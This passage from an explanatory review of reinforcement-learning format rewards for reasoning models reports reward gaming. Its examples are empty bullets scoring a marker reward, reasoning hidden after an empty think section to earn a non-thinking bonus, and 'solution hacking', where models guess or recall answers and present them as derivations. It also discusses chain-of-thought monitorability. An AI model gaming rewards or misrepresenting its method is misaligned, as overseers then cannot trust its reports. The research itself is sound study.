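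Zhang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, and accuracy improved. It improved again when they stopped dividing by response length and standard deviation. But the responses became noticeably shorter, and the model tended to describe the video without analyzing the answer options. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which required little logical reasoning. The think sections in these outputs were on topic but lacked the step from the video to the answer, an omission that no length threshold would reliably catch.

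### Reasoning that people can't follow

The text between the tags can also change for reasons unrelated to skipping the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, and reports more of it when the training prompts were also multilingual. The researchers first fine-tuned the later model, R1, on thousands of examples with a conversational style of thinking. In the second round of reinforcement learning, they also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures made the text incoherent.

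The language reward added for R1 gives 0.95 to a chain of thought with 190 English words and 10 Chinese ones when the target is English. It measures only language mixing, which is one cause of poor readability, so fluent English filler scores 1.0.

Language mixing may be useful to the model, but the evidence conflicts. In *Logic-RL*, Chinese words appeared in the think section and became steadily more common, although all the training data was in English. Xie and colleagues found that responses with certain foreign words generally earned lower answer scores, and concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. They also speculate that some Chinese tokens might produce internal states that the training happens to favor, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

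*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment that changes the text. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, models were significantly more accurate when they could switch freely between English and Chinese than when they were restricted to one language. The researchers also compared models at different stages of development and traced the mixing mainly to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

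The restriction might account for part of the gap, because blocking words the model would otherwise have written could itself disrupt the reasoning. But the researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether each language switch would help. Using its predictions during generation gave better results than single-language output on every dataset, which suggests that at least some switches are useful.

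Difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks and in scientific and technical subjects, and *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* also linked mixing to difficulty. If hard puzzles lead to both Chinese words and wrong answers, responses with Chinese words will score lower even if the words do no harm. *Logic-RL* compares responses that did and didn't contain a given word, so it can't rule this out. The MATH500 experiment is better evidence about cause, though it used different models and tasks.

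Reinforcement learning does not always increase language mixing. When Wu and colleagues let their 7-billion-parameter model choose its language freely, about 47% of its output in the first pass through the training data was in English and 42% in Chinese. By the second pass, 83% was in English. For Thai questions, the starting model answered in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41%, but by the third pass it answered in English 99.7% of the time. No reward favored English. The English reasoning still contained words from the language of the question, but an English speaker could read most of it, though perhaps a Thai speaker who asked the question could not.

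Readability depends on the reader. Someone who knows both English and Chinese can follow a chain of thought that mixes them when other readers can't, so language mixing is a mild case of unreadable reasoning. The reader may also be another model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies legibility in systems where several models work together, because developers use chains of thought to monitor one model with another and to train smaller models.

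More serious cases involve text that looks like gibberish to any reader. A comment on the LessWrong post *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that experiments on such text may appear to contradict each other. In one setup, the model might write gibberish and not use it. In another, it might use the gibberish but do just as well with ordinary words in its place, and in a third, it might lose accuracy when the gibberish is removed. The commenter hypothesizes that models learn to use such text unless developers take steps to prevent it. This is a conjecture, but distinguishing these cases is useful for choosing a remedy.

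Developers can detect an empty think section by its length and irrelevant text by reading it. Unreadable text requires an experiment, because a person who can't follow it also can't tell whether it matters. If replacing it with plain language leaves accuracy unchanged, developers can train the model to write plainly with little loss of performance. If accuracy falls, the text probably helped the model reach its answers, and a reward for readability would reduce performance, as DeepSeek's language reward did slightly. Such a reward could also teach the model to write readable text in the think section while working out the answer in some other way.

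## Do step markers stand for real steps?

Besides tags and minimum lengths, a format check can look for step markers inside the think section. A step marker is a word or label that signals a reasoning step, such as "Step 3", a bullet or "wait". A program can count markers easily, and developers have rewarded both their number and their order.

### Counting markers

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, trained small models to support decisions about hospital patients. One of their optional rewards is

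*r* = min(1, *k* / 3)

where *k* is the number of step markers in the think section. "Step N:" labels, numbered items, bullets and transition words all count. Suppose a model gives this output to the earlier question about 12 pens at 2 dollars for three:

```
Think section:
-
-
-
Answer section:
8 dollars
```

If the pattern treats a dash at the start of a line as a bullet, *k* is 3 and the three empty bullets earn the full reward of 1. A model that writes "Twelve pens make four packs of three. Each pack costs 2 dollars. The total is 8 dollars." earns 0, because its working contains no markers. Nagar and colleagues also have an optional penalty for repeated three-word sequences, but the output with empty bullets is too short to repeat one.

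Nagar and colleagues take their main reward from another model, which grades each output against a list of clinical criteria and gives 0 to any output with empty reasoning. Bullets alone would therefore earn little reward. They found the marker reward useful for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but not for an 8-billion-parameter one, and used it to stabilize the smaller model's early training. A fourth marker adds nothing, so the marker reward stops rising once nearly every output has three.

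### Rewarding the order of tags

Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, asked for a tag at the start of every sentence of reasoning. They chose 23 of the tags that DeepSeek-R1 used most often, then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 tagged solutions. One of their GRPO rewards compares each output with every other output in its group. For each pair, a program finds the longest sequence of tags that both outputs contain in the same order. It then computes *s*, the length-corrected share of the first output's text that belongs to the matching steps.

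| Output being scored | Output it is compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Right answer | *s* |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | 1 − *s* |
| Wrong answer | Right answer | *s* − 1 |
| Wrong answer | Wrong answer | −*s* |

The reward is the average of these scores. It encourages tag sequences common among right answers and discourages those common among wrong ones. It is never negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one, so the model can't get a positive reward from tags alone.

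Among right answers, though, the score depends only on the tags and the lengths of the steps. Dong and Fan added the length correction to stop the model from padding its steps. A matching step that is longer than its counterpart in the other output gets a weight equal to the counterpart's length divided by twice its own. Otherwise, its weight is 1 minus its own length divided by twice the counterpart's. Two right answers with the same tags and 20-token steps each score 0.5. If one of them cuts every step to 2 tokens, its score rises to 0.95 and the other's falls to 0.05. The correction therefore discourages padding but rewards nearly empty steps, as long as the answer stays right.

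The trained model did not go that far. Its solutions to MATH500 problems shrank from 1,873 tokens to 1,504 on average, while accuracy stayed between 84.3% and 84.5% at the reported checkpoints. This could mean that the model cut waste or that it never needed some of the steps.

Their other reward depends on how steps are connected. It uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones, to build a network from the question through the steps to the answer. A step's importance is the flow the network loses when that step is removed, and the reward is higher when importance is spread evenly. This comes closer to measuring the structure of the reasoning than counting tags does. But attention to a step doesn't show that changing the step would change the answer, and some good solutions depend on one decisive step. Average accuracy across six mathematics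 benchmarks rose from 50.7% after fine-tuning to 52.6%, a small gain compared with standard deviations of about 5 points.

### Words that go with right answers

In the *Logic-RL* experiments on knights and knaves puzzles, Xie and colleagues compared the answer scores of outputs with and without particular words. Outputs containing "verify", "re-evaluate", "wait" or "yet" scored higher, but those containing "recheck" scored lower. The researchers suggest this is probably because "recheck" signals that the model is unsure of its answer.

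Outputs with "reevaluate" also scored lower, but those with "re-evaluate" scored much higher. A hyphen can't make a check more thorough, so this pair is a useful test of the method. Xie and colleagues found that "reevaluate" almost never appeared in the outputs, so a few failures could determine its average. They suggest that the model handles spellings that were common in its pretraining data more easily.

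Correlations like these can help predict which outputs are right, at least for the same model on the same kind of puzzle. But they can't show that the word "verify", or the check it refers to, made an output right. The word may be more common in correct outputs because a model that is stuck may never reach a consistent solution to verify. Puzzle difficulty could also explain part of the correlation, as with the Chinese words in the same outputs. If a developer rewarded "verify" because of this correlation, the model could earn the reward by adding the word to outputs that contain no check.

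Word counts can also rise during training because responses get longer. In *Logic-RL*, responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 training steps. If a word occurred at random once per 1,000 tokens on average, about 39% of the shorter responses would contain it, compared with about 86% of the longer ones. *SRPO* (2025), a report on large-scale reinforcement learning (a different method with the same name rewards reflection that improves the answer), found that reflective phrases appeared in more responses as training went on. It concludes that the model developed "self-verification" ability, but longer responses could account for some of the increase.

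Some reflective wording also appears before reinforcement learning. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined the "aha moment", when a model supposedly learns to reflect during training. They found reflective patterns in the base models and called some of them "Superficial Self-Reflection".

Their follow-up, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), extended the search to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. The base model also wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. The researchers left "wait" out of their keyword list because it produced too many false positives, but even stricter phrases produced some. In one example, "check again" was an instruction to try the next value of *k* in a search.

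Liu and colleagues then tested whether responses with reflection were more accurate in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model than most in this literature. For each question that had produced at least one reflective response, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, reflective responses were no more accurate. Chance would produce a similar split if reflection made no difference. Comparing responses to the same question removes the problem of question difficulty in the *Logic-RL* analysis, but a model may still reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would hide a benefit.

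### Removing the words

A stronger test is to remove the markers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that suppressing marker tokens did little harm to models trained by reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms that answer.

Some markers may affect the answer even if suppressing them lowers average accuracy only slightly. A model that can't write "wait" may check its work in other words. Reflection can also spoil correct answers, which offsets its benefits in the average. If it corrected five answers in 100 and spoiled four, suppressing it would lower accuracy by one point even though it had affected nine answers. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, saw this harm while training Qwen2.5-32B. In what the group calls "Oops Moments", the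 model reached a correct result and then changed it during redundant self-reflection.

Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% while writing it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not take its place. The models may still have checked their work without using such words, but they didn't need "wait" to improve.

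By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces used the word, though their base models did not. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each training stage, started using it during a middle stage of pretraining whose data included thinking traces. So a model can learn the marker by imitation, before it is rewarded for right answers.

The researchers also taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with the word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of its responses had initially hit the length limit and received no reward, so pressure to be brief might have removed the word. But the word also disappeared in a control run with a limit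 of 8,192 tokens.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* claims that useless text stays because nothing removes it. Kou and colleagues' result complicates this claim, because training with a reward for right answers completely removed a planted marker. A reward for the number of markers would have encouraged the model to keep it, although they didn't test one.

Reinforcement learning can raise the rate of "wait" as well as lower it. In the released training run for OLMo-3 that skipped supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. One solution from that run contains the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which doesn't correct anything. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, the rate fell slightly.

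### Does "wait" follow mistakes?

Some markers can be useful even if many do nothing. To test whether the model writes "wait" in response to errors, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue from each version. They checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity, *d*′ |
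|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory. It converts both percentages to positions on a normal curve and takes the difference, so 0 means "wait" is equally likely whether or not there is an error. After training, the model wrote "wait" more often both when there was an error and when there wasn't, but it distinguished the two cases better.

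This is the best evidence here that markers can accompany real checking even when most of them serve no purpose. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. With the rates after training, about 24% of the "waits" would follow an error and the rest would follow a sound step. Most of the "waits" would be unnecessary, but the model would still react to nearly three in four errors.

Because the test altered the text before the marker, it shows that errors cause the model to write "wait", but not that the model then repairs them. It also covers only arithmetic errors in one model's training run. In a separate blind check of 60 sentences, experts' labels put the rate of real revisions at 1.3% before training and 15.9% after, which suggests that the model was revising more. But labels from one of the two language models that graded the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Developers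 who use a model to judge whether reflection is real should therefore compare its judgments with human labels first.

A reward that counts markers would undermine this signal, because a "wait" after a sound step would get the same reward as one after an error. A model would get the most reward by writing "wait" after every step, and the word would then no longer indicate where the errors are.

### Real steps on another route

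Steps can also contribute to the answer without being the reasoning that the format suggests. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry to eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They asked for step-by-step solutions with full reasoning and looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer through guessing, search or recall at the step where the problem calls for a derivation.

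In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that they lay near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around that value, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. These steps produced the answer, so they would probably pass a test of causal use, but they bypassed the number theory that the problem was meant to examine. In another case, a model working out the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and only then wrote a two-line justification. A template with a "derivation" section would accept both solutions.

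A panel of models identified the hacks. The hack rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among answers that counted as correct, 44.1% of GPT-4.1's were hacks, compared with 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's.

Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions to test the panel. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers treat their hacking rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But with those error rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions. The figures for models that hack rarely could therefore be too high.

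Checking each step for mistakes doesn't solve the problem, since a numerical search can be free of errors without being a derivation. When the researchers ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 14.7% of the hacked ones and flagged 53.0% of the honest ones for small slips.

One of the researchers' countermeasures required the model to name its method before starting, avoid listed shortcuts, and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The model was allowed to give up if it had guessed. On the harder problems, hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of problems on which the model gave up rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of hacks fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. The labels were tested together with the bans and the option to give up, so their own effect is unknown, but the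 combination mostly replaced shortcuts with abstentions and didn't produce more derivations.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, since an outcome reward gives a correct guess the same credit as a derivation and gives no credit for giving up. They call for a controlled training experiment to test this. Their comparison of model versions doesn't settle the question, because successive versions differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, and better models also have less need to guess. Hack rates fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Among Claude Opus models, they fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

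## What happens when the reasoning section is optional?

A format check usually rejects an output that has no think section. If developers accept such outputs, they can see whether a model keeps writing the section during training when it no longer has to. *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The strict reward required a think section followed by an answer section with a boxed final answer. The composite reward also accepted an answer section alone, or several alternating think and answer sections. For the earlier question about 12 pens, a boxed "8 dollars" between answer tags would fail the strict check and pass the composite one.

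The researchers added an accuracy reward of 3 for a right answer and −5 for a wrong or unreadable one. The composite format reward was 3 for a pass and −4 for a failure. They trained with variants of GRPO and DAPO, and with REINFORCE++. They expected the models to reason at length about hard problems and skip the reasoning section on easy ones. They report that every composite run instead ended with outputs containing only an answer section, which they call the "Cognitive Shortcut".

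Each cell below gives accuracy in percent under the strict reward, then under the composite reward.

| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Yi 6B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 72.4 / 73.1 | 92.4 / 85.5 | 86.2 / 82.9 | 89.5 / 84.8 | 85.1 / 83.8 | 94.6 / 86.4 |
| rStar-Coder (programming) | 55.8 / 53.5 | 73.2 / 73.6 | 64.1 / 59.2 | 74.0 / 72.6 | 68.3 / 63.7 | 76.1 / 72.3 |
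| ReClor (logic) | 73.2 / 69.4 | 80.1 / 73.8 | 78.3 / 72.7 | 81.0 / 76.5 | 68.4 / 65.1 | 85.5 / 81.2 |
| Planning-Mystery (planning) | 58.3 / 55.9 | 77.5 / 73.8 | 74.9 / 70.6 | 76.8 / 77.3 | 71.2 / 67.7 | 81.2 / 76.5 |

The strict reward did better in 21 of the 24 pairs, by as much as 8.2 points for Gemma-3 12B on GSM8K. The composite reward did better in the other three, by 0.7 points or less. The strict reward's average lead over all pairs was about 3.6 points. The researchers call these results "notably mixed" in the table's caption, but describe them in the text as a consistent and significant loss for the composite reward. The text is more accurate, although without repeated runs we can't tell how much of a two-point gap is noise.

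The reported computing budget is hard to reconcile with this table. Sanyal and colleagues report that a typical run, for one model on one dataset, took 7.5 GPU hours and the whole project took about 200, enough for about 27 typical runs. The table alone has 48 entries, so either many runs were much shorter than typical, or the entries don't all come from separate training runs.

### Did the reasoning disappear, or only its tags?

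The two groups of models also had different system prompts. Under the strict reward, the prompt told the model that it first needed to think. Under the composite reward, the prompt said "You can choose to think whenever you feel appropriate" and suggested thinking when the model was not comfortable answering. Sanyal and colleagues consider this wording neutral and attribute the difference in behavior to the reward. But a confident model that follows the second prompt would skip the section regardless of the reward, so some of the effect may come from the prompt.

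Outputs without a think section can still contain reasoning. The paper's appendix has three pairs of sample outputs from Qwen-2.5 7B. In two of them, the model trained with the composite reward dropped the think tags but kept some of its working in the answer section. On a question about a boat and a river, it began by defining the boat's speed as *s* and ended with speeds of 10 and 2 km/h (the right speeds are 10 and 4). On a geometry question, it started from the area of the circle and reached a wrong angle. On the third question, about four boys who share the cost of a boat, it wrote only a number, which was also wrong.

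Sanyal and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and they didn't study what the models wrote in the think section under the strict reward. The three strict samples contain relevant working and right answers, but we can't tell from three chosen samples what the rest were like. The experiment shows that these models stopped writing the section when it became optional, but not whether they used it to reason when it was required. The higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that they did.

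### Why would training drop a section that helps?

Once the composite format reward is saturated, the accuracy reward should favor the think section wherever it helps. The reward values suggest an explanation for why this correction may come too late, but Sanyal and colleagues didn't test it.

Passing the composite format check is worth 7 points (3 against −4), and a right answer is worth 8 (3 against −5). If thinking raises the chance of a right answer by 8.2 percentage points, as the strict reward did for Gemma-3 12B on GSM8K, it adds 0.082 × 8 ≈ 0.66 points to the average reward. An answer-only output makes up this difference if it passes the format check 9.4 percentage points more often (0.094 × 7 ≈ 0.66). This is plausible early in training, since an answer section needs two tags and the longer layout needs four in the right order. Training would then favor the short layout, and by the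 time the model made few formatting mistakes, its samples might no longer include a think section for the accuracy reward to reinforce.

Sanyal and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which they call the Principle of Least Resistance. They propose that during reinforcement learning, a model masters the simplest rewarded behavior first and often doesn't progress beyond it. They tested this with three further experiments on formats.

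### Three formats of increasing difficulty

The easy format required only a boxed answer. The medium format also required answer tags around the boxed answer, and the hard format added a think section. The researchers first gave the same reward for each format and let the rewards add up, so an output in the hard format received all three.

In the results, the researchers report that the easy reward reached its maximum within about 200 to 300 steps. The medium reward rose next, and the hard reward began to climb after the medium reward had increased substantially. In the introduction, however, they write that the models never learned the hard format. The description in the results is more specific, and it means the models were learning to write the think section, but later than the other parts.

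The order in which the three curves rose was partly guaranteed. Any output in the hard format also meets the two easier requirements, so at least as many outputs must always earn the easy reward as the hard one. The curves could have risen together but not in reverse order, so the finding is the delay between them. The accuracy reward also encouraged the easy format, because an answer outside a box scored −5 even if it was right.

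In the second experiment, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for the easy format, 2 for the medium and 4 for the hard, so an output with a full think section earned 7 points and one with just a box earned 1. The easy reward still rose first. The medium and hard rewards hardly moved for 150 to 200 steps, then rose almost together. The researchers describe learning after a delay here, which conflicts with their claim in the abstract that the collapse persists even when the think-then-answer format has up to four times the weight.

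In the last experiment, an output could earn only one of three equal rewards, so learning the easy format was no longer a step toward the hard one. In every run the model settled on the easy format, and the other two rewards stayed at their starting penalty. This is the clearest of the three results, because the prompt asked for both sections and the models still didn't produce them in a form that earned the reward.

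The easy format accepts any text that ends with a boxed answer, so a model could choose it, drop the tags, and still write a full page of working. The hard format may also have been too strict. As printed, its pattern allows no space or line break between the think and answer sections, and nothing between the boxed answer and the closing tag. The strict reward in the main experiment did allow whitespace between the sections. If the models separated the sections with a line break, every attempt at the hard format failed, and training could not reinforce it. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the models avoided the think section or that they wrote it with the wrong spacing.

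### Loosening the KL penalty

A KL penalty could slow a model's loss of initial habits, such as writing a think section. To test this, Sanyal and colleagues trained with the composite reward at penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3. With the weaker penalty, the model moved further from its starting point, earned more reward and wrote shorter outputs. With the stronger penalty, its reward stayed lower. In a separate run of about 1,200 steps, divergence from the starting model jumped around step 600, then the reward rose and the outputs became much shorter.

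The researchers conclude that the model takes the shortcut only if it is free to move away from its starting behavior. That fits the plots, but the comparison of the two penalties covers only about 250 steps and shows rewards between roughly −8 and −4. If every output had passed the format check, the average reward would have been at least −2, the total for a valid format with a wrong answer. So even under the weaker penalty, many outputs were still failing the check, and the model had not yet settled on the answer-only format.

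A stronger penalty also slows anything else a model might learn, including correct formatting and better answers. The run with a coefficient of 0.3 kept longer outputs, but the researchers don't show that those outputs contained better reasoning or more correct answers. They liken the run at 0.1 to training with no penalty, although DeepSeek's coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of that. These results suggest that a KL penalty can delay the loss of a reasoning section, but they don't show that it protects the section's contents.

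### When the section is empty and the reasoning continues

The opposite can also happen, with an empty think section followed by a great deal of thinking. This happens in hybrid reasoning models, which can either think at length or answer directly. To save computation, developers often train them with a higher reward for a right answer without thinking than for one with it. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, describe how models exploit the way developers detect thinking. An output counts as "non-thinking" if the think section closes immediately, so the model can close it and do its usual exploring in what should be a short solution.

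Their example comes from AutoThink, an earlier training method. Asked how long a woman's walk and coffee stop take, the model closed the reasoning section immediately. It then wrote passages containing "Wait" and "Alternatively", closed the section a second time, and gave the right answer, 204 minutes. After AutoThink's first training stage, outputs labeled non-thinking were almost as long as those labeled thinking, averaging 10,845 and 11,976 tokens respectively on 2024 AIME problems.

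Gan and colleagues keep AutoThink's basic rewards and add a penalty for non-thinking outputs that are too long:

| Output | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the think section | 1 | 0 |
| Empty think section, within the token limit | 2 | −1 |
| Empty think section, over the token limit | −2 | −2 |

Without the last row, a model can raise its average reward by moving its reasoning out of the think section. Suppose it solves a problem 80% of the time with long reasoning and 50% of the time without it. Reasoning in the think section gets an average reward of 0.8, and a real direct answer gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same long reasoning after an empty think section gets 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, the highest of the three. In general, if the model has the same chance *p* of a right answer after moving the reasoning, its average reward goes from *p* to 3*p* − 1, which is higher whenever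 *p* is above one half.

A single token limit for every question catches this behavior poorly, because long deliberation about 1 + 1 may use fewer tokens than a plain worked solution to a competition problem. A limit high enough to allow honest solutions to hard problems therefore misses hidden deliberation on easy ones.

Gan and colleagues set the limit separately for each question. When a reasoning model thinks, it follows the think section with a short, clean solution. They take the average length of these solutions among the sampled outputs for the question and double it, which leaves room for a direct answer that is slightly longer than usual. If three thinking outputs end with solutions of 300, 400 and 500 tokens, the average is 400 and the limit is 800. A right answer after an empty think section then earns a reward of 2 at 700 tokens and −2 at 3,000. If no sampled output used the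 think section, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems with and without the limit, and looked for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in outputs with an empty reasoning section. Without the limit, the share with such words rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. With the limit, it was 5.1% at step 500. The researchers treat these words as signs of hidden thinking, but output length is better evidence. Outputs with an empty reasoning section averaged 837 tokens across five benchmarks, compared with 5,876 for AutoThink after its first stage.

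Even with the limit, the model could still reason when it left the think section empty. On one problem about a continued fraction, the starting model wrote 1,342 tokens of thinking and a 479-token solution. The limit removed the long exploration. The trained model left the section empty, but its 579-token solution still worked through the fraction step by step to the right answer, 142.

The trained model also kept using the think section for hard problems. It left the section empty on fewer than 2% of AIME problems and on 11% to 29% of problems in the three easier benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, and the average output fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Since most AIME outputs still had a think section, they were shorter mainly because the thinking was shorter, which isn't explicitly rewarded. One possible cause is the 16,000-token limit during training, because the starting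 model averaged more than that on the 2024 AIME problems and a truncated output usually has no answer to reward.

### Teaching a model that it may skip

In both of these experiments, models could earn full reward without filling in the think section. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that allowing models to skip reasoning is sometimes not enough to make them do so. They trained vision-language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to skip reasoning on easy questions, with a method called TON. The format reward still required think tags, but the section could be empty, and no reward favored brevity.

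When the researchers only changed the prompt, encouraging the model to leave the reasoning section empty on simple questions, it rarely did so. Across all outputs, it left the section empty twice on GeoQA, a set of school geometry problems, and never on AITZ, a set of phone-navigation tasks. The researchers also tried a reward of 1 point for an empty section, but the reward stayed at zero for the first 100 steps because the model never wrote an empty section that could earn it.

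TON therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning. For the counting and geometry tasks, the model receives each question with its correct answer and writes a reasoning text that leads to that answer. (AITZ comes with reasoning already written.) The researchers then replace half of these texts, at random, with two line breaks and fine-tune the model on the mixture. Afterwards they train it with GRPO, using rewards for format and accuracy. Because the model already samples outputs with and without reasoning, GRPO can compare their accuracy rewards on the same question.

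| Task and model size | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: tokens | TON: accuracy | TON: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (counting objects), 3B | 93.5% | 227 | 98.5% | 28 |
| GeoQA, 3B | 37% | 272 | 51% | 96 |
| GeoQA, 7B | 44% | 1,069 | 61% | 112 |
| AITZ, 3B | 59% | 3,664 per task | 59% | 922 per task |
| AITZ, 7B | 23% | 3,272 per task | 45% | 908 per task |

The GeoQA gains are the least reliable numbers here. Wang and colleagues state in an appendix that they tested on the training questions. The plain GRPO models also had no supervised stage on GeoQA or CLEVR, and if TON's supervised stage used the same geometry questions, the TON model had already been trained on the answers. In one sample, given a tangent to a circle and an angle of 36 degrees, the TON model left its think section empty and gave the right answer, 27 degrees, while the GRPO model reasoned at length and reached 54. The TON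 model may have worked out the angle internally or memorized it in training. The CLEVR test used 200 unseen questions, and the plain GRPO runs on AITZ did include a supervised stage, so those comparisons are fairer.

On AITZ, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 74% accuracy when it always included the think section, using 88 tokens per step, and 58% when it always left it out, using 29. After supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 67% with the section and 39% without it. Reasoning clearly helped on this task, yet TON also reached 74% on what appears to be the same measure, with about a quarter of the text per task. The TON model probably reasoned only on steps where it made a difference. To confirm this, the researchers would have had to empty the remaining think sections and check whether the answers got worse.

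The share of empty reasoning sections rose during training on all three benchmarks, whether the fine-tuning data had 20%, 50% or 80% of its reasoning removed. Sections that contained reasoning stayed about as long as under plain GRPO. Some of the rise in empty sections could come from GRPO's bias toward short successful outputs rather than from the model learning which questions need reasoning.

These results limit what "least resistance" can mean. An empty think section is about the simplest thing a model can write between two tags, but the model didn't learn to write one in training until supervised examples had made it one of its usual outputs. Under the composite reward of Sanyal and colleagues, the model dropped the tags too, and the prompt described answering without them, which may have made the short format much easier to sample. Outputs in their longest plotted KL run also got shorter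 only after about 600 steps, while Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps on AITZ and CLEVR and 300 on GeoQA.

A model that has learned a short format won't necessarily drift toward it. In *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three modes of reasoning, from a direct reading of the image to extended deliberation. Every mode kept the think tags. When they then trained a model with only answer and format rewards, its outputs averaged 412 tokens, and it had the lowest accuracy of the variants compared.

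The full method has the model answer each training question twice in each mode. It scores the modes by accuracy, efficiency, and how well the reasoning matches the image, then rewards the model for choosing the best-scoring mode when it has a free choice. Another reward discourages using one mode for everything. During training, the model freely chose the best-scoring mode 75% of the time, up from 40%, and its outputs averaged 67 tokens. Forcing the direct mode on every question reduced the average only to 57 tokens, but lowered accuracy on EMMA, a benchmark that requires reasoning about images, from 27.3% to 22.1%.

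## Can rewarded sections carry real reasoning?

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence so far that a model can fill a required template with reasoning it actually follows. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write every solution in six tagged sections, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO.

| Section | What the model should write | What the GRPO rewards check |
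|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The question in its own words | Tags |
| Facts | The given quantities and constraints | Tags |
| Plan | Numbered steps, without calculations | Tags |
| Think | A derivation that cites the first three sections | Tags, and the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" |
| Final answer | The result and a brief justification | Tags, and whether the answer is right |
| Self-assessment | A short audit and a confidence score from 0 to 10 | Tags, and how well the score fits the outcome |

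The fine-tuning examples taught much more than this layout. Qwen3-8B wrote them one section at a time, with a separate prompt for each. It could read all the earlier sections as it wrote, including its plan when it wrote the derivation. The derivation prompt told it to cite the earlier sections when it used them and to correct any mistakes it found there. Sun and colleagues started with 10,000 mathematics problems, discarded the solutions with wrong answers, and fine-tuned on the remaining 8,000 or so.

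### A reward for three words

For GRPO, the researchers used 2,000 problems, including 1,400 that Qwen3-8B had failed, and sampled four outputs for each. They set the KL penalty to zero. The total reward was

*R* = 0.25 × (correctness + tags + references + confidence)

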